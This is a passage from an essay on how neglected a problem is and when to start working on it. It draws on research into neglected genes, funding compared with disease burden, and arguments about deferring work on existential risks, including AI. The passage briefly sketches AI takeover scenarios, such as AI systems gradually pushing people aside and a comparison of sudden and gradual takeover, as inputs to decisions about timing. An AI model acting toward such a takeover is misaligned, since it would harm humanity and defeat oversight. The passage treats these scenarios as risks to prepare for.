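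As a crude illustration, we can turn these figures into the exponent *a* from the earlier models, which measures how fast importance rises with effort. If a gene's chance of showing a sign of importance were the same thing as its importance, *a* would be between

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 13} \approx 0.43 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 13} \approx 0.63$$

or about 0.4 to 0.6. With logarithmic returns, an extra paper on a little-studied gene would then be worth 2.6 to 4.3 times as much as one on a heavily studied gene. With square-root returns it would be worth 0.7 to 1.2 times as much, so the advantage would more or less vanish.

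This calculation is too rough to treat as an estimate. Genes that are three times as likely to show a sign of importance aren't necessarily three times as important. Both signs miss some important genes and pick out some unimportant ones, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The calculation also uses only the two ends of the range and leaves out how hard each gene is to study. The exponent was meant for problems that look alike to the person choosing between them, but biologists could see many of the differences between these genes.

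Funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, follows much the same pattern as papers. The features in Stoeger and colleagues' model, along with the dates of discovery in other species, predicted how much the NIH had spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that described known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. How easy a gene was to study therefore predicted its funding better than its known links to diseases did.

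The newest genome-wide study, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), gives the sceptic more support. It compared human genes with those of the rhesus macaque and divided the rate of mutations that change the protein by the rate of mutations that leave it the same. This ratio would be about 1 if changes to a protein made no difference to survival, and it falls as natural selection removes more of those changes. The median was 0.077 for the 500 most-studied genes and 0.131 for a random sample from the less-studied half of the genome. The less-studied genes also tended to have evolved more recently and to be less active.

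The little-studied genes seem somewhat less important on average, but 0.131 is still far below 1, so most changes to their proteins must have been harmful. The sample left out genes with fewer than ten papers, for which the difference might be larger. Low activity is also an ambiguous sign, because it may make a gene less important but also makes it harder to study.

### Switching off the ignored genes

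Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, tested ignored genes by blocking them in fruit flies. They built a database that scores every protein on how much biologists know about it, using a standard catalogue of gene functions. They then picked the 629 fly genes that scored 1 or less, also existed in humans, and were present in at least 80 per cent of the available animal genomes. For 358 of these, a library of fly stocks had a line with inserted DNA that could block the gene by RNA interference, which makes cells destroy the RNA copies they need to produce the protein.

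When Rocha and colleagues blocked each gene throughout the body, all or almost all of the flies failed to reach adulthood in 162 of the 358 lines. Other researchers then reported that in some of the library's lines, the inserted DNA was at a place in the genome where it caused severe defects whichever gene it was supposed to block. Rocha and colleagues tested for this fault and discarded every affected line, all but one of which had made the blocked gene seem essential. Of the 260 genes that remained, 62 (24 per cent) affected viability. Without the correction, the figure would have been 45 per cent.

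The researchers ran seven further tests on the other 198 genes, looking for effects that earlier geneticists were likely to have missed. They measured male fertility, female fertility, wing growth, the clumping of a faulty protein in the eye, survival without amino acids, survival on food containing the poison paraquat, and how fast the flies climbed. Another 59 genes affected at least one of these. Five of the genes that affected male fertility have human counterparts involved in primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disease of the tiny moving hairs on cells.

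RNA interference sometimes blocks the wrong gene, so Rocha and colleagues retested seven of the results by disrupting the gene itself with CRISPR, a gene-editing method. The retests confirmed four. If the same proportion of the 59 were real, there would be about 34 such genes, but the true proportion could be quite different because the researchers chose which results to retest.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that these genes did not deserve their neglect. This seems right for the genes they tested, but they had chosen those genes for being conserved, meaning evolution has kept them in most animals over hundreds of millions of years. A gene that does nothing useful rarely lasts that long, so there was strong independent evidence that the genes mattered before anyone blocked one. The experiment therefore can't show that neglected genes in general are important. Rocha and colleagues also didn't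 screen a matched set of well-studied genes. Neglect would be no evidence against a gene if blocking well-studied conserved genes also affected viability in 24 per cent of cases, but it would be quite strong evidence if the figure were 60 per cent.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison for fission yeast, a single-celled fungus. They counted how many of its genes are essential, meaning that the yeast can't grow without them even in favorable laboratory conditions.

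| | Essential | Not essential | Share that is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes with a known role | 1,278 | 3,098 | 29.2% |
| Conserved genes with no known role | 18 | 392 | 4.4% |

From these figures, 1.4 per cent of essential genes are in the bottom row, compared with 11.2 per cent of non-essential genes. The likelihood ratio is about 1/8, so learning that nobody knows what a yeast gene does should make a biologist much less confident that it is essential. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the top row includes genes that aren't conserved. But conserved genes are probably more likely to be essential, so a fairer comparison might well widen the gap.

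This is what we should expect if a lack of findings is evidence only where people have looked. Checking whether yeast grows without a gene is about the simplest test in genetics, and any gene that yeast can't grow without attracts attention at once. After decades of such tests, few essential genes remain unexplained. The pattern is very different for effects that geneticists don't routinely look for. Wood and colleagues found that only 3.6 per cent of the 676 uncharacterised yeast genes affected growth or survival under standard conditions, but 26.1 per cent did so when the yeast was exposed to particular chemicals. In baker's yeast, 34 per cent of genes affect growth under standard conditions, and 97 per cent are needed for the best growth under at least one of many harsher conditions. A yeast gene's obscurity is therefore good evidence that yeast can live without it in the laboratory, but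 poor evidence that yeast could live without it in the wild.

Similarly, a laboratory that studies behaviour can easily overlook an immune disorder in its own mice, according to *Predicting human disease mutations and identifying drug targets from mouse gene knockout*. Large screening projects avoid this by giving every mouse the same wide range of tests, whether or not the missing gene is well known. The Sanger Institute's *How mice teach us about disease* (2013) reports that, among the first 250 genes in one such project, unknown genes were just as likely as known ones to underlie features of disease.

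The fly experiment lacked this comparison. On this measure the likelihood ratio is about 1, so neglect is no evidence against a gene. The first 250 genes may not be typical of the rest, and a test that counts any abnormality can hide differences in severity. Still, the mouse and yeast results are compatible, because biologists have already found most of the genes whose loss is immediately fatal to yeast but were much worse at guessing which genes would affect an animal's health.

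### Where ignored genes drop out

Modern experiments can test nearly every gene at once, yet some genes are still neglected. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) considered three possible reasons: understudied genes might rarely show up in the results, the scientists who find them might leave them out of the write-up, or later scientists might not follow them up.

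They examined several hundred experiments of four types. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed significantly at least once, and these were no better studied than genes in general. The titles and abstracts of the papers mentioned only 161 of them, which were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited these studies mentioned 692 of the genes, which were about as well studied as the 161. So the experiments detect obscure genes, but scientists drop them somewhere between getting the results and publishing them, and later papers that cite the work rarely return to them.

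Some of this has innocent explanations. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, and 18,295 is nearly all the protein-coding genes, so a change in one experiment out of 148 is a very weak sign that a gene is important. But lack of space can't explain why the genes that scientists do mention are nearly always familiar. Richardson and colleagues checked 45 possible factors and found that 33 were associated with which genes scientists chose to mention. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public repository stocked a plasmid for the gene (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with it). They suspect this reflects how many groups already study the gene and make such materials.

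Little-studied genes can have strong evidence linking them to disease. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet according to Stoeger and colleagues nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that it helps keep the junctions between cells stable. Richardson and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the genes an NIH programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on Alzheimer's.

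A young scientist has good personal reasons to leave such genes alone. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* points out that new faculty members typically have contracts of five years or less and grants of a few hundred thousand dollars. Working out what an unknown gene does can easily take more time and money than that. Funders also want preliminary results, which don't exist for a gene that nobody has studied. Rocha and colleagues cite evidence that junior scientists who work on little-studied genes are less likely to end up running their own laboratory. Stoeger and colleagues found that even NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative research go to the same popular genes as other NIH grants.

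Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on obscure genes have tended to get more citations than papers on popular genes. Scientists' common fear that nobody will cite such papers therefore seems mistaken. But the comparison covers only published papers, and a scientist who spends three years on an unknown gene and finds nothing may have no paper to count. So the average attempt to study an obscure gene could be bad for a career even if the average successful project does very well.

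Technical obstacles explain less of the neglect than they once did. Of the genes that had never been the sole subject of a full publication, 83 per cent already had some published data that could help a scientist plan an experiment. Stoeger and colleagues nevertheless estimated that, at the current rate, scientists would need at least five decades to study every gene adequately. The peers and funders who decide what gets studied seem to be a larger obstacle now than the difficulty of studying the genes.

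### Research effort and the burden of disease

The usual measure of a disease's importance is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, compared NIH funding for 27 conditions with their burden in the United States, using DALYs and four other measures. They left HIV out of the main analysis because its funding was so high for its burden that it dominated the results. In 2019, differences in burden accounted for between 0.8 and 5.1 per cent of the variation in funding, depending on the measure. Over the whole period since 1994, DALYs accounted for the most variation, an average of about 13 per cent.

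Other studies have found a closer match. *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health* cites a well-known 1999 study in which DALYs explained 39 per cent of the variation, and a later one that found 33 per cent for 2006. With so few conditions, the result depends heavily on which are included and on the statistical method. Within skin disease, *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* found a correlation of 0.32 for 2021–2022, or about 10 per cent of the variation. Itching and melanoma each got around four times the share of funding that would match its burden.

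These figures probably understate how much one can learn from neglect in general, because all 27 conditions were prominent enough to have their own line in the NIH accounts. A list that included trivial ailments such as hiccups, which get hardly any research funding, would show a stronger relationship between funding and burden. But among diseases already recognised as serious, a small budget is very weak evidence of a small burden.

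The same is true worldwide, and research responds slowly when the burden changes. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) matched 8.6 million papers to 16 groups of diseases. Cancers and neurological disorders had a larger share of the papers than of the burden, while heart disease and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share. Diseases that mainly affect rich, research-intensive regions tended to get more papers than their share of the burden would warrant.

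Between 1999 and 2019, the mismatch between diseases' shares of research and their shares of the burden fell by about half. The improvement came from a decline in infectious and other communicable diseases that had been under-researched all along, rather than from a shift in research. Schmallenbach and colleagues tested this with two hypothetical histories. When they kept each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the burden change, the mismatch fell almost exactly as it did in reality. It didn't fall at all when they let only the research change, even if they allowed research up to ten years to catch up. COVID-19, which scientists took up within months, was a clear exception. Because the analysis divides diseases into only sixteen groups, research may have shifted within a group without showing up here.

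Research on dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, seems to follow the current burden of the disease more than its growth. According to *Global disparities in dengue, climate, and extreme weather research*, countries with more dengue in 2023 had somewhat more papers, but countries where dengue had increased faster since 1990 did not.

A mismatch between research output and disease burden doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* gives these figures for five causes of poor sight.

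| Condition | Share of the burden | Share of the papers | Papers' share divided by burden's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive disorders, such as short sight | 45.4% | 23.2% | 0.5 |
| Cataract | 44.7% | 29.8% | 0.7 |
| Glaucoma | 5.2% | 30.6% | 5.9 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Trachoma | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.3 |

DALYs measure a disease's importance but not the tractability of research on it, so someone who looked only at these ratios would wrongly move researchers from glaucoma to short sight. Glasses already correct most short sight, and a routine operation cures cataracts. The burden persists mainly because many people can't get glasses or surgery, and another paper would do little about that. Nobody can yet restore the sight that glaucoma destroys, so research has more to offer there.

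Some uneven funding has other justifications. Carter and Gevorkian note that work on HIV led to treatments for hepatitis C and taught scientists a great deal about the immune system. They are more critical of the funding for Alzheimer's disease, whose share rose sharply after a political decision in 2016 although its share of the disease burden hadn't changed. They also blame inertia, since established laboratories keep winning grants for the same disease after good treatments exist. Research on genes shows similar inertia.

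### No such screen for catastrophes

Biologists can test whether a neglected gene matters by removing it and observing what happens. *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium* describes a project in which 21 institutes in 15 countries aim to do this for every protein-coding gene in the mouse, and which has recently given priority to understudied genes. Nobody can test possible catastrophes this way. Disease burden can't show how much an existential risk matters either, because it counts people who are already ill or dead, and an existential risk has no victims to count until it is too late to prevent the catastrophe.

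The list of genes is also nearly complete, and almost everything on it is real. Stoeger and colleagues are certain that most protein-coding genes have some biological relevance, so a scientist who picks an ignored one at random will probably find that it does something. A list of possible existential risks has no natural limit, and most of the unfamiliar ideas on it will turn out to be wrong. Even if a quarter of neglected conserved genes are essential to a fly, the share of neglected theories about existential risk that are true could be below one in a hundred.

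Rocha and colleagues avoided this difficulty by selecting conserved genes. For a proposed danger, the nearest equivalent is evidence about its mechanism that is valid regardless of how many people work on the problem, such as whether human immune cells can recognise mirror-image molecules. But biologists know that conservation is a good sign of a gene's importance because they have checked it against the measured effects of thousands of genes, and people who judge existential risks can't check their signs of importance this way.

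The habits that keep scientists on familiar genes could easily affect research on catastrophes too, since both kinds of research depend on grants, short contracts and the opinions of colleagues. But the size of the effect could be very different. A new danger may not belong to any field, while even an ignored gene belongs to one with journals, laboratories and funders. The exponent of 0.4 to 0.6 comes from people choosing among 20,000 similar objects that they all know exist, and we have no good reason to expect the same number when hardly anyone has heard of the problem.

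## The argument that others will take the problem up once it is urgent

A researcher who has concluded that a neglected danger is real may still leave it alone because she expects governments, companies and other scientists to deal with it when they have to. This argument is strongest for the most important problems, because other people will be most motivated to solve those.

### What people would pay to stay alive

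The philosopher William MacAskill put a figure on this keenness in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. A user called OscarD had suggested that more people will want to prevent extinction than to improve the far future in other ways, which would make work on extinction easier but less neglected. MacAskill agreed, and replied on 17 March with a calculation. The US government uses a figure of about $10 million per "statistical life" to estimate what Americans will pay to lower their own risk of death. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of them should therefore be worth more than $1 trillion. With a population of about 340 million, it comes to

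$$0.001 \times 340\text{ million} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$3.4\text{ trillion}$$

or $10,000 a head. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend such sums. He treats them as a sign of latent demand, meaning willingness to pay for a solution that people would show if they came to see the danger as real. He expects this demand to turn into action gradually, as evidence for dangers such as engineered pandemics builds up. Some people, he adds, disagree and expect the world to be caught almost completely off guard.

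Christopher Clay objected that the $10 million figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than what the public wants. He noted that governments spend far more per life on air transport than on preventing disease. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the discussion, agreed. He said departments use the figure to choose between investments, and thought it made no sense to extrapolate it to extinction because its designers had much smaller trade-offs in mind.

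They are right about the number. By the same reasoning, a cut of 10 percentage points would be worth $340 trillion, more than ten times what the United States produces in a year. But the deferral argument would hold with much less money. One per cent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, which would transform a field of ten people. Clay's comparison is a bigger problem for the argument, because it suggests that spending depends on who would be blamed as well as how many people would die.

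### Counting the people who come later

If the deferral argument is even partly right, the usual head counts are misleading. Suppose ten people work on each of two problems, one that must be solved within a year and one within fifty. By head count they are equally neglected, but the urgent problem will get 10 worker-years before its deadline, while the distant one will get 500 even if its field never grows, and about 2,100 if the field grows by 5 per cent a year. With logarithmic returns, an extra worker-year is worth V/*r*, and here *r* should be the total worker-years by the deadline instead of the total so far.

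People who haven't started yet reduce how much today's worker contributes, even though she can pick the easiest tasks, because the next person would do those tasks if she didn't. Whichever task she chooses, the whole group in the end gets slightly further than it would have without her, and that last stretch is the hardest.

People who describe long-term dangers as neglected often compare the harm over a century with the spending in a single year. This makes the dangers look more neglected than they are.

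### When Robin Hanson would start

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), has argued for well over a decade that it is too early to put much effort into the dangers of advanced AI. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave two general reasons for waiting, which are that people will know more about the problem later and that resources they save now will have grown by then. These reasons apply to nearly every distant problem, so he thinks anyone who wants to start early needs a special reason, such as that the chance to influence events will soon disappear.

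He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would have been crazy to build up a field of research so early, and that people should start only when the time left until they need the field roughly matches the time it takes to build. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he changed the year to 1500 and argued that attempts to control a technology work best when people have experience of real systems in use.

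The analogy is less convincing for dangers that people already have the knowledge to study. Nobody in the year 1000 knew any nuclear physics, but the immunology that makes mirror bacteria frightening had been published for decades before anyone put it together. The important question is whether people can do useful work with what they know now, and no one can determine that from a date.

Even Hanson said that the right amount of effort is "not zero at any time", because someone always has to be asking whether it is time to start, and has to understand the problem well enough to tell. For AI, he thought a dozen people could be fine, or perhaps 100 if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He suggested a tracking system that would alert everyone else when it was time. His argument therefore gives almost no support to someone who wants to stay out of a field of ten people,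 though it does count against becoming the thousandth person in a field.

### What has to go right

Leaving a problem to others is safe only if all of the following are true:

- People will see a warning before the danger arrives.
- The warning will leave them enough time to respond.
- They can make up for a late start by adding more workers.
- The people who could pay for the work, or do it, will care about the outcome.
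- Nobody will take an irreversible step in the meantime.

If each of these had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be only 33 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since a world that gets a clear warning is more likely to get an early one, so the actual chance would be somewhat higher.

Suppose the researcher could solve the problem by herself, and let D be the probability that others would otherwise solve it in time. Her work is then worth 1 − D times what it would be worth if nobody else would ever try. If D is 33 per cent, her work loses a third of its value. D would have to reach 90 per cent to cancel a tenfold advantage from working on a neglected problem. A vague expectation that somebody will step in doesn't justify a probability that high.

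### Will there be a warning, and will it come early enough?

Hanson's best example of a problem that can wait is the car crash. Each crash kills only a few people, so engineers can study the crashes that happen and then improve the cars. He thinks most technologies fail like this, often and on a small scale. When engineers look for failures that have never happened, as they do for a nuclear plant, they work from a detailed design, and he doubts they could do it from an abstract description.

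This is a fair account of most technologies, but some dangers may not cause a minor accident before a major one. If mirror bacteria can do what the scientists fear, a single escape from a laboratory could do irreversible harm. The warning would have to come before any accident, for example from progress towards a living mirror cell, and only people who already understood the danger would recognise that progress as a warning. So the argument for deferring work on the problem depends on a few people working on it early.

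Hanson also worries about crying wolf. Enthusiasts have been announcing for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, and he thinks people may not believe them when it does. He fears the same for AI. But he blames the 100,000 fans who talk about the subject in public, and says that 100 experts on their own would have much less trouble being believed. This is a good reason not to start a loud campaign too soon, but quiet research carries much less of this risk.

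Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how suddenly the danger appears. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in a single leap, the average wait is 200 years, and the leap is equally likely in any year. The chance of it happening is then 0.5 per cent next year and about 5 per cent within ten years. Hanson accepts that people would have to prepare at once in that case. But if progress comes in many small steps, and researchers have taken 70 years to get halfway, they are very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five.

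Hanson thought past innovation suggested that progress would come in small steps, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Forecasts have since become much shorter. The longest timeline that MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) has AI systems doing all AI research by the end of 2045. Anyone who had timed their work by Hanson's forecast would have had to start decades earlier than planned.

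### Can more people make up for lost time?

Hanson argued in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* that solving a problem usually depends on the total resources spent, not on time, and that AI risk didn't look like an exception. If so, a large effort after the warning would be as good as a small one that starts now, and it would be better informed.

One commenter replied that the problem was more like inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and even fifty Einsteins wouldn't have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to its duration times the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, 1,000 people working for two years after a warning would achieve only as much as ten people working for six years before it.

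Extra people are much more useful when the problem needs one breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption. Suppose each team has a 5 per cent chance of success per year, independently of the others. If twenty teams work for one year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, the same as if one team worked for twenty years. But if each discovery has to build on the one before, the twenty teams will spend most of the year waiting for earlier results.

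Dai also questioned whether saving resources for later makes sense. A researcher can't create more future researchers by not working today. A funder can invest the money, but after a clear warning there will be plenty of money and too few qualified people to fund. Hanson answered that the debate is pointless unless we can move some of the scarce resource, whatever we call it. Dai accepted that people could work on a different cause now, but that is a choice between problems and doesn't help with AI risk later.

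### Who will care, and what they might do first

Latent demand varies widely between problems. MacAskill thinks there is almost none for making sure that people put the resources outside our solar system to their best use, or for making an AI that kills us all leave behind a somewhat better future. He doesn't expect society to put massive resources into such questions even if there were signs that they were pressing. In some cases people will want the opposite of what is best, because the best outcome would require sacrifices from those who are alive or powerful today. The deferral argument fails for these problems, and a person who cares about them should expect them to stay neglected. The same goes for the donor in the earlier example who cares about insects.

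People who take up a problem once it is urgent also need organisations to fund or join. MacAskill recalls once being very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover or engineered pathogens. He credits years of early research, and the founding of organisations that could absorb money and staff, with proving him wrong. Without that work, people who became alarmed later would have had few places to donate or apply for jobs.

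A clear warning and a worried public may come too late if someone has already taken an irreversible step. One of Dai's commenters imagined AI systems pushing people aside over several years. Everybody could watch it happen, but there would be too much money in the systems for anyone to stop using them, and too little time to work out from scratch how to align them. Publishing a recipe for a dangerous organism is also irreversible.

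Early work on a problem helps only if its effects last. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued at the symposium that extinction is permanent, while the effects of trying to improve a society's values may fade long before they matter. They would last if some event locked those values in, and MacAskill thinks such an event is more likely this century than extinction. If Mogensen is right and no such event is near, someone who wants to improve the values of the 23rd century could reasonably leave that work to people in the 22nd.

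### Ord on which work to do early

People who don't want to defer still have to decide what to do first. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that some kinds of work are better done early than others. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk was larger, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. If she had waited until the danger was closer, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

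Four other effects favour an early start:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from changing course early.
- Self-improvement: skills, influence and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people now may produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some work has to happen in stages, as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth. (Ord is least sure of this one.)

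Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research is less than a tenth as valuable if done decades early, and that work on growth or direction is ten times as valuable if done early. He recommended more work on growth and direction over the next decade, and more research on particular risks after that. He allowed exceptions because some early research shows whether a risk is credible, and because a movement that never gets beyond abstractions is hard to keep together.

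When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a median date of about 2040 or 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. Much of the case for holding back on research into AI depended on having that much time. That case still seems sound for a danger that really is decades away.

Ord's point about growth is also a problem for the deferral argument. If early workers recruit and train many of the later ones, a person who stays out because they expect help to come later reduces how much help will come.

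### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord assumed that most of the danger was decades away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what changes if nobody knows when it will come. He compared two versions of the AI safety problem, S (for "soon"), in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and L (for "later"), in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out later arrivals because work done in 2015 would then matter less.

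Almost everyone at the time thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon, which seems a good reason to prepare for it coming late. But if AI came soon, only the people already around would have had time to work on the problem, so each of them would have done a larger share of the work. Whether this outweighs the low probability of AI coming soon depends on how low that probability is and how much larger each person's share would be.

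The value of a little extra work on problem X is

$$v(X) = p(X) \times m(X)$$

where *p*(X) is the probability of facing that problem and *m*(X) is the chance that one more unit of work solves it. Since nobody knew how hard either problem was, Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns:

$$m(X) \propto \frac{n(X)}{r(X)}$$

Here *r*(X) is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need the solution, including work they haven't started yet. He counts only as much of each piece of work as is relevant. The term *n*(X) measures nearsightedness, or how useful a unit of work is today compared with one done when the danger is close. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives the first model:

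$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was false, so in his second model he assumed the opposite extreme, where work attracts more work and the total on each problem grows exponentially. If someone raises the total by 1 per cent, it stays 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

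Suppose a problem has had 100 worker-years so far, and the total will reach 1,000 if the deadline is early and 10,000 if it is late. One extra worker-year now leads to 10 extra by the early deadline or 100 by the late one. But with logarithmic returns, each worker-year is worth a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large, so the benefit is the same in both cases. The deadline drops out, and all that matters is how large an increase one more unit is today. If *h*(X) is the work done on the problem up to now, the model is

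$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

The model has no term for nearsightedness, presumably because most of the work an early researcher prompts happens later, when people can see better. It also assumes that growth does not level off before the deadline and that neither problem draws people to the other. Cotton-Barratt thought the growth assumptions were probably unrealistic and favoured L.

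The full version of each model also includes a ratio comparing how widely the possible difficulty of each problem is spread. He dropped it from the simple versions because it can't be large. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would be 2. He dropped a ratio of growth rates from the simple version of the second model for a similar reason.

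He then collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked.

| Ratio | What it compares | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Probability of facing each problem | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L) | Relevance of work done today | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S) | Total work by the deadline | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
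| *h*(L)/*h*(S) | Work done so far | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt had deliberately made the models err in opposite directions, and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were broadly similar in value, and that people should perhaps give more attention to the soon scenario. He thought work on the later problem was useful mainly for attracting more work.

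These conclusions are only as strong as the guesses behind them. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every term and 153 with the highest, while the second ranges from 0.17 to 17. The ratio of total work is also easy to get wrong, because the models use the average of 1/*r*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *r*. If the later problem is equally likely to get 100 or 10,000 worker-years, the average is 5,050, but the value of extra work is the same as if the total were certain to be 198.

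Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the answer. With square-root returns and the same medians, the first model gives about 1.04, and the soon problem loses its advantage. The second model gives about 0.21, because a 1 per cent increase is now worth more when the total is larger. The case for preparing for early dangers is therefore much stronger if returns are logarithmic.

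The guesses are too out of date to use today. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ends in 2035, and the median researcher in 2015 thought AI was four or five times as likely to come in the fifty years after 2035 as before it. Forethought's three scenarios are for 2027, 2035 and 2045, so two of them fall within his "soon". The models are still usable, and they would work for any danger whose timing is uncertain.

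Cotton-Barratt also suggested a reason why early scenarios might stay neglected. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon. In nearly all of the other 99 per cent of cases, people will look back and think there was never any chance. Somebody who spent twenty years preparing will seem to have wasted them, even if preparing was a good decision.

### How expected help changes the choice

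A simple example shows the difference that later help can make. In it, three dangers would be equally bad and are equally hard to prevent, and each has ten people working on it today. The returns to work on each danger are logarithmic.

| When the danger arrives | Who works on it until then | Total worker-years | Value of one more worker-year today |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 10 people throughout | 50 | 208 |
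| In 50 years, without warning | 10 people throughout | 500 | 21 |
| In 50 years, after 10 years of warning | 10 people for 40 years, then 1,000 for 10 | 10,400 | 1 |

The last column sets the value for the late, visible danger at 1. Even if that danger were a hundred times as likely as the one due in five years, an extra worker-year would still do more good on the earlier one. Allowing for nearsightedness as well would widen the gap.

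So the deferral argument is a good reason not to work on dangers that are distant and will be easy to see coming. For anyone who cares about existential risk in general, it is also a reason to work on dangers that are near or hard to see coming. Expected help doesn't make that work any more productive. It makes the work more valuable only by comparison, because other people will deal with the distant, visible dangers but not with these.

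The same reasoning applies within a single problem. A commenter on Dai's post supposed that a sudden AI takeover and a gradual one were equally likely, and that the gradual one would give enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. People willing to act today should then prepare for the sudden one and leave the gradual one to more reluctant funders. With logarithmic returns, this is right as long as a takeover has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being sudden.

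MacAskill and Taylor point out that a later date would also give people already working on AI risk more time to recruit, invest and learn. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6. They also estimate that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. They conclude that skilled people who can start at once should probably prepare for the earlier date, and that funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, since spending large sums well takes time. They call this a rough note and say they could have ranked the dates differently if they had done the same exercise on another day.

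### Can philosophy wait until AI alignment is solved?

AI raises philosophical questions, such as what makes a life go well and how much the interests of digital minds should count. One argument for leaving them until later is that if researchers solve alignment, people will have honest and very capable AI systems to ask, and if researchers fail, the answers will hardly matter. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that researchers solve alignment and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that AI systems will help us settle a question well and in time. Early work on that question would then matter in only 12 per cent of cases.

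Dai thinks the safest ways of aligning AI require answers to several hard philosophical problems, so he rejects the idea that philosophy can wait until after alignment. He thinks finding those answers could take a century even if people start now, and considers the task pretty hopeless if they wait for a clear warning that AI is ten years away. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected people to make progress once they could see what the systems were like. Dai asked why they couldn't do both.

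The disagreement is easier to settle for particular questions than for philosophy as a whole. The question of how people should share out distant galaxies can surely wait, provided that nobody fixes the answer in the meantime. The question of how to tell a sound philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one is much harder to put off, because people will need the answer to judge what the AI systems tell them. Philosophers have no equivalent of the computer programs that check mathematical proofs. They have long been asking clever, honest people about the treatment of farmed animals, and the answers still differ.

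Philosophical mistakes also give little warning. A society that adopts the wrong theory of what is good for people may not notice anything going wrong, so the question may never become urgent. And the people best qualified to help have been slow to do so. Six years after publishing a list of alignment problems that philosophers could work on, Dai wrote that a few philosophers had called it helpful or said they would think about working on some of the problems, but that he knew of no concrete follow-ups. This is only one person's impression. He thinks that if something about academic philosophy is keeping people away, fixing that might be more valuable than working on the problems directly, though as an outsider he finds it hard to see what the obstacle is.

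## How effort followed danger: ozone, asteroids and COVID-19

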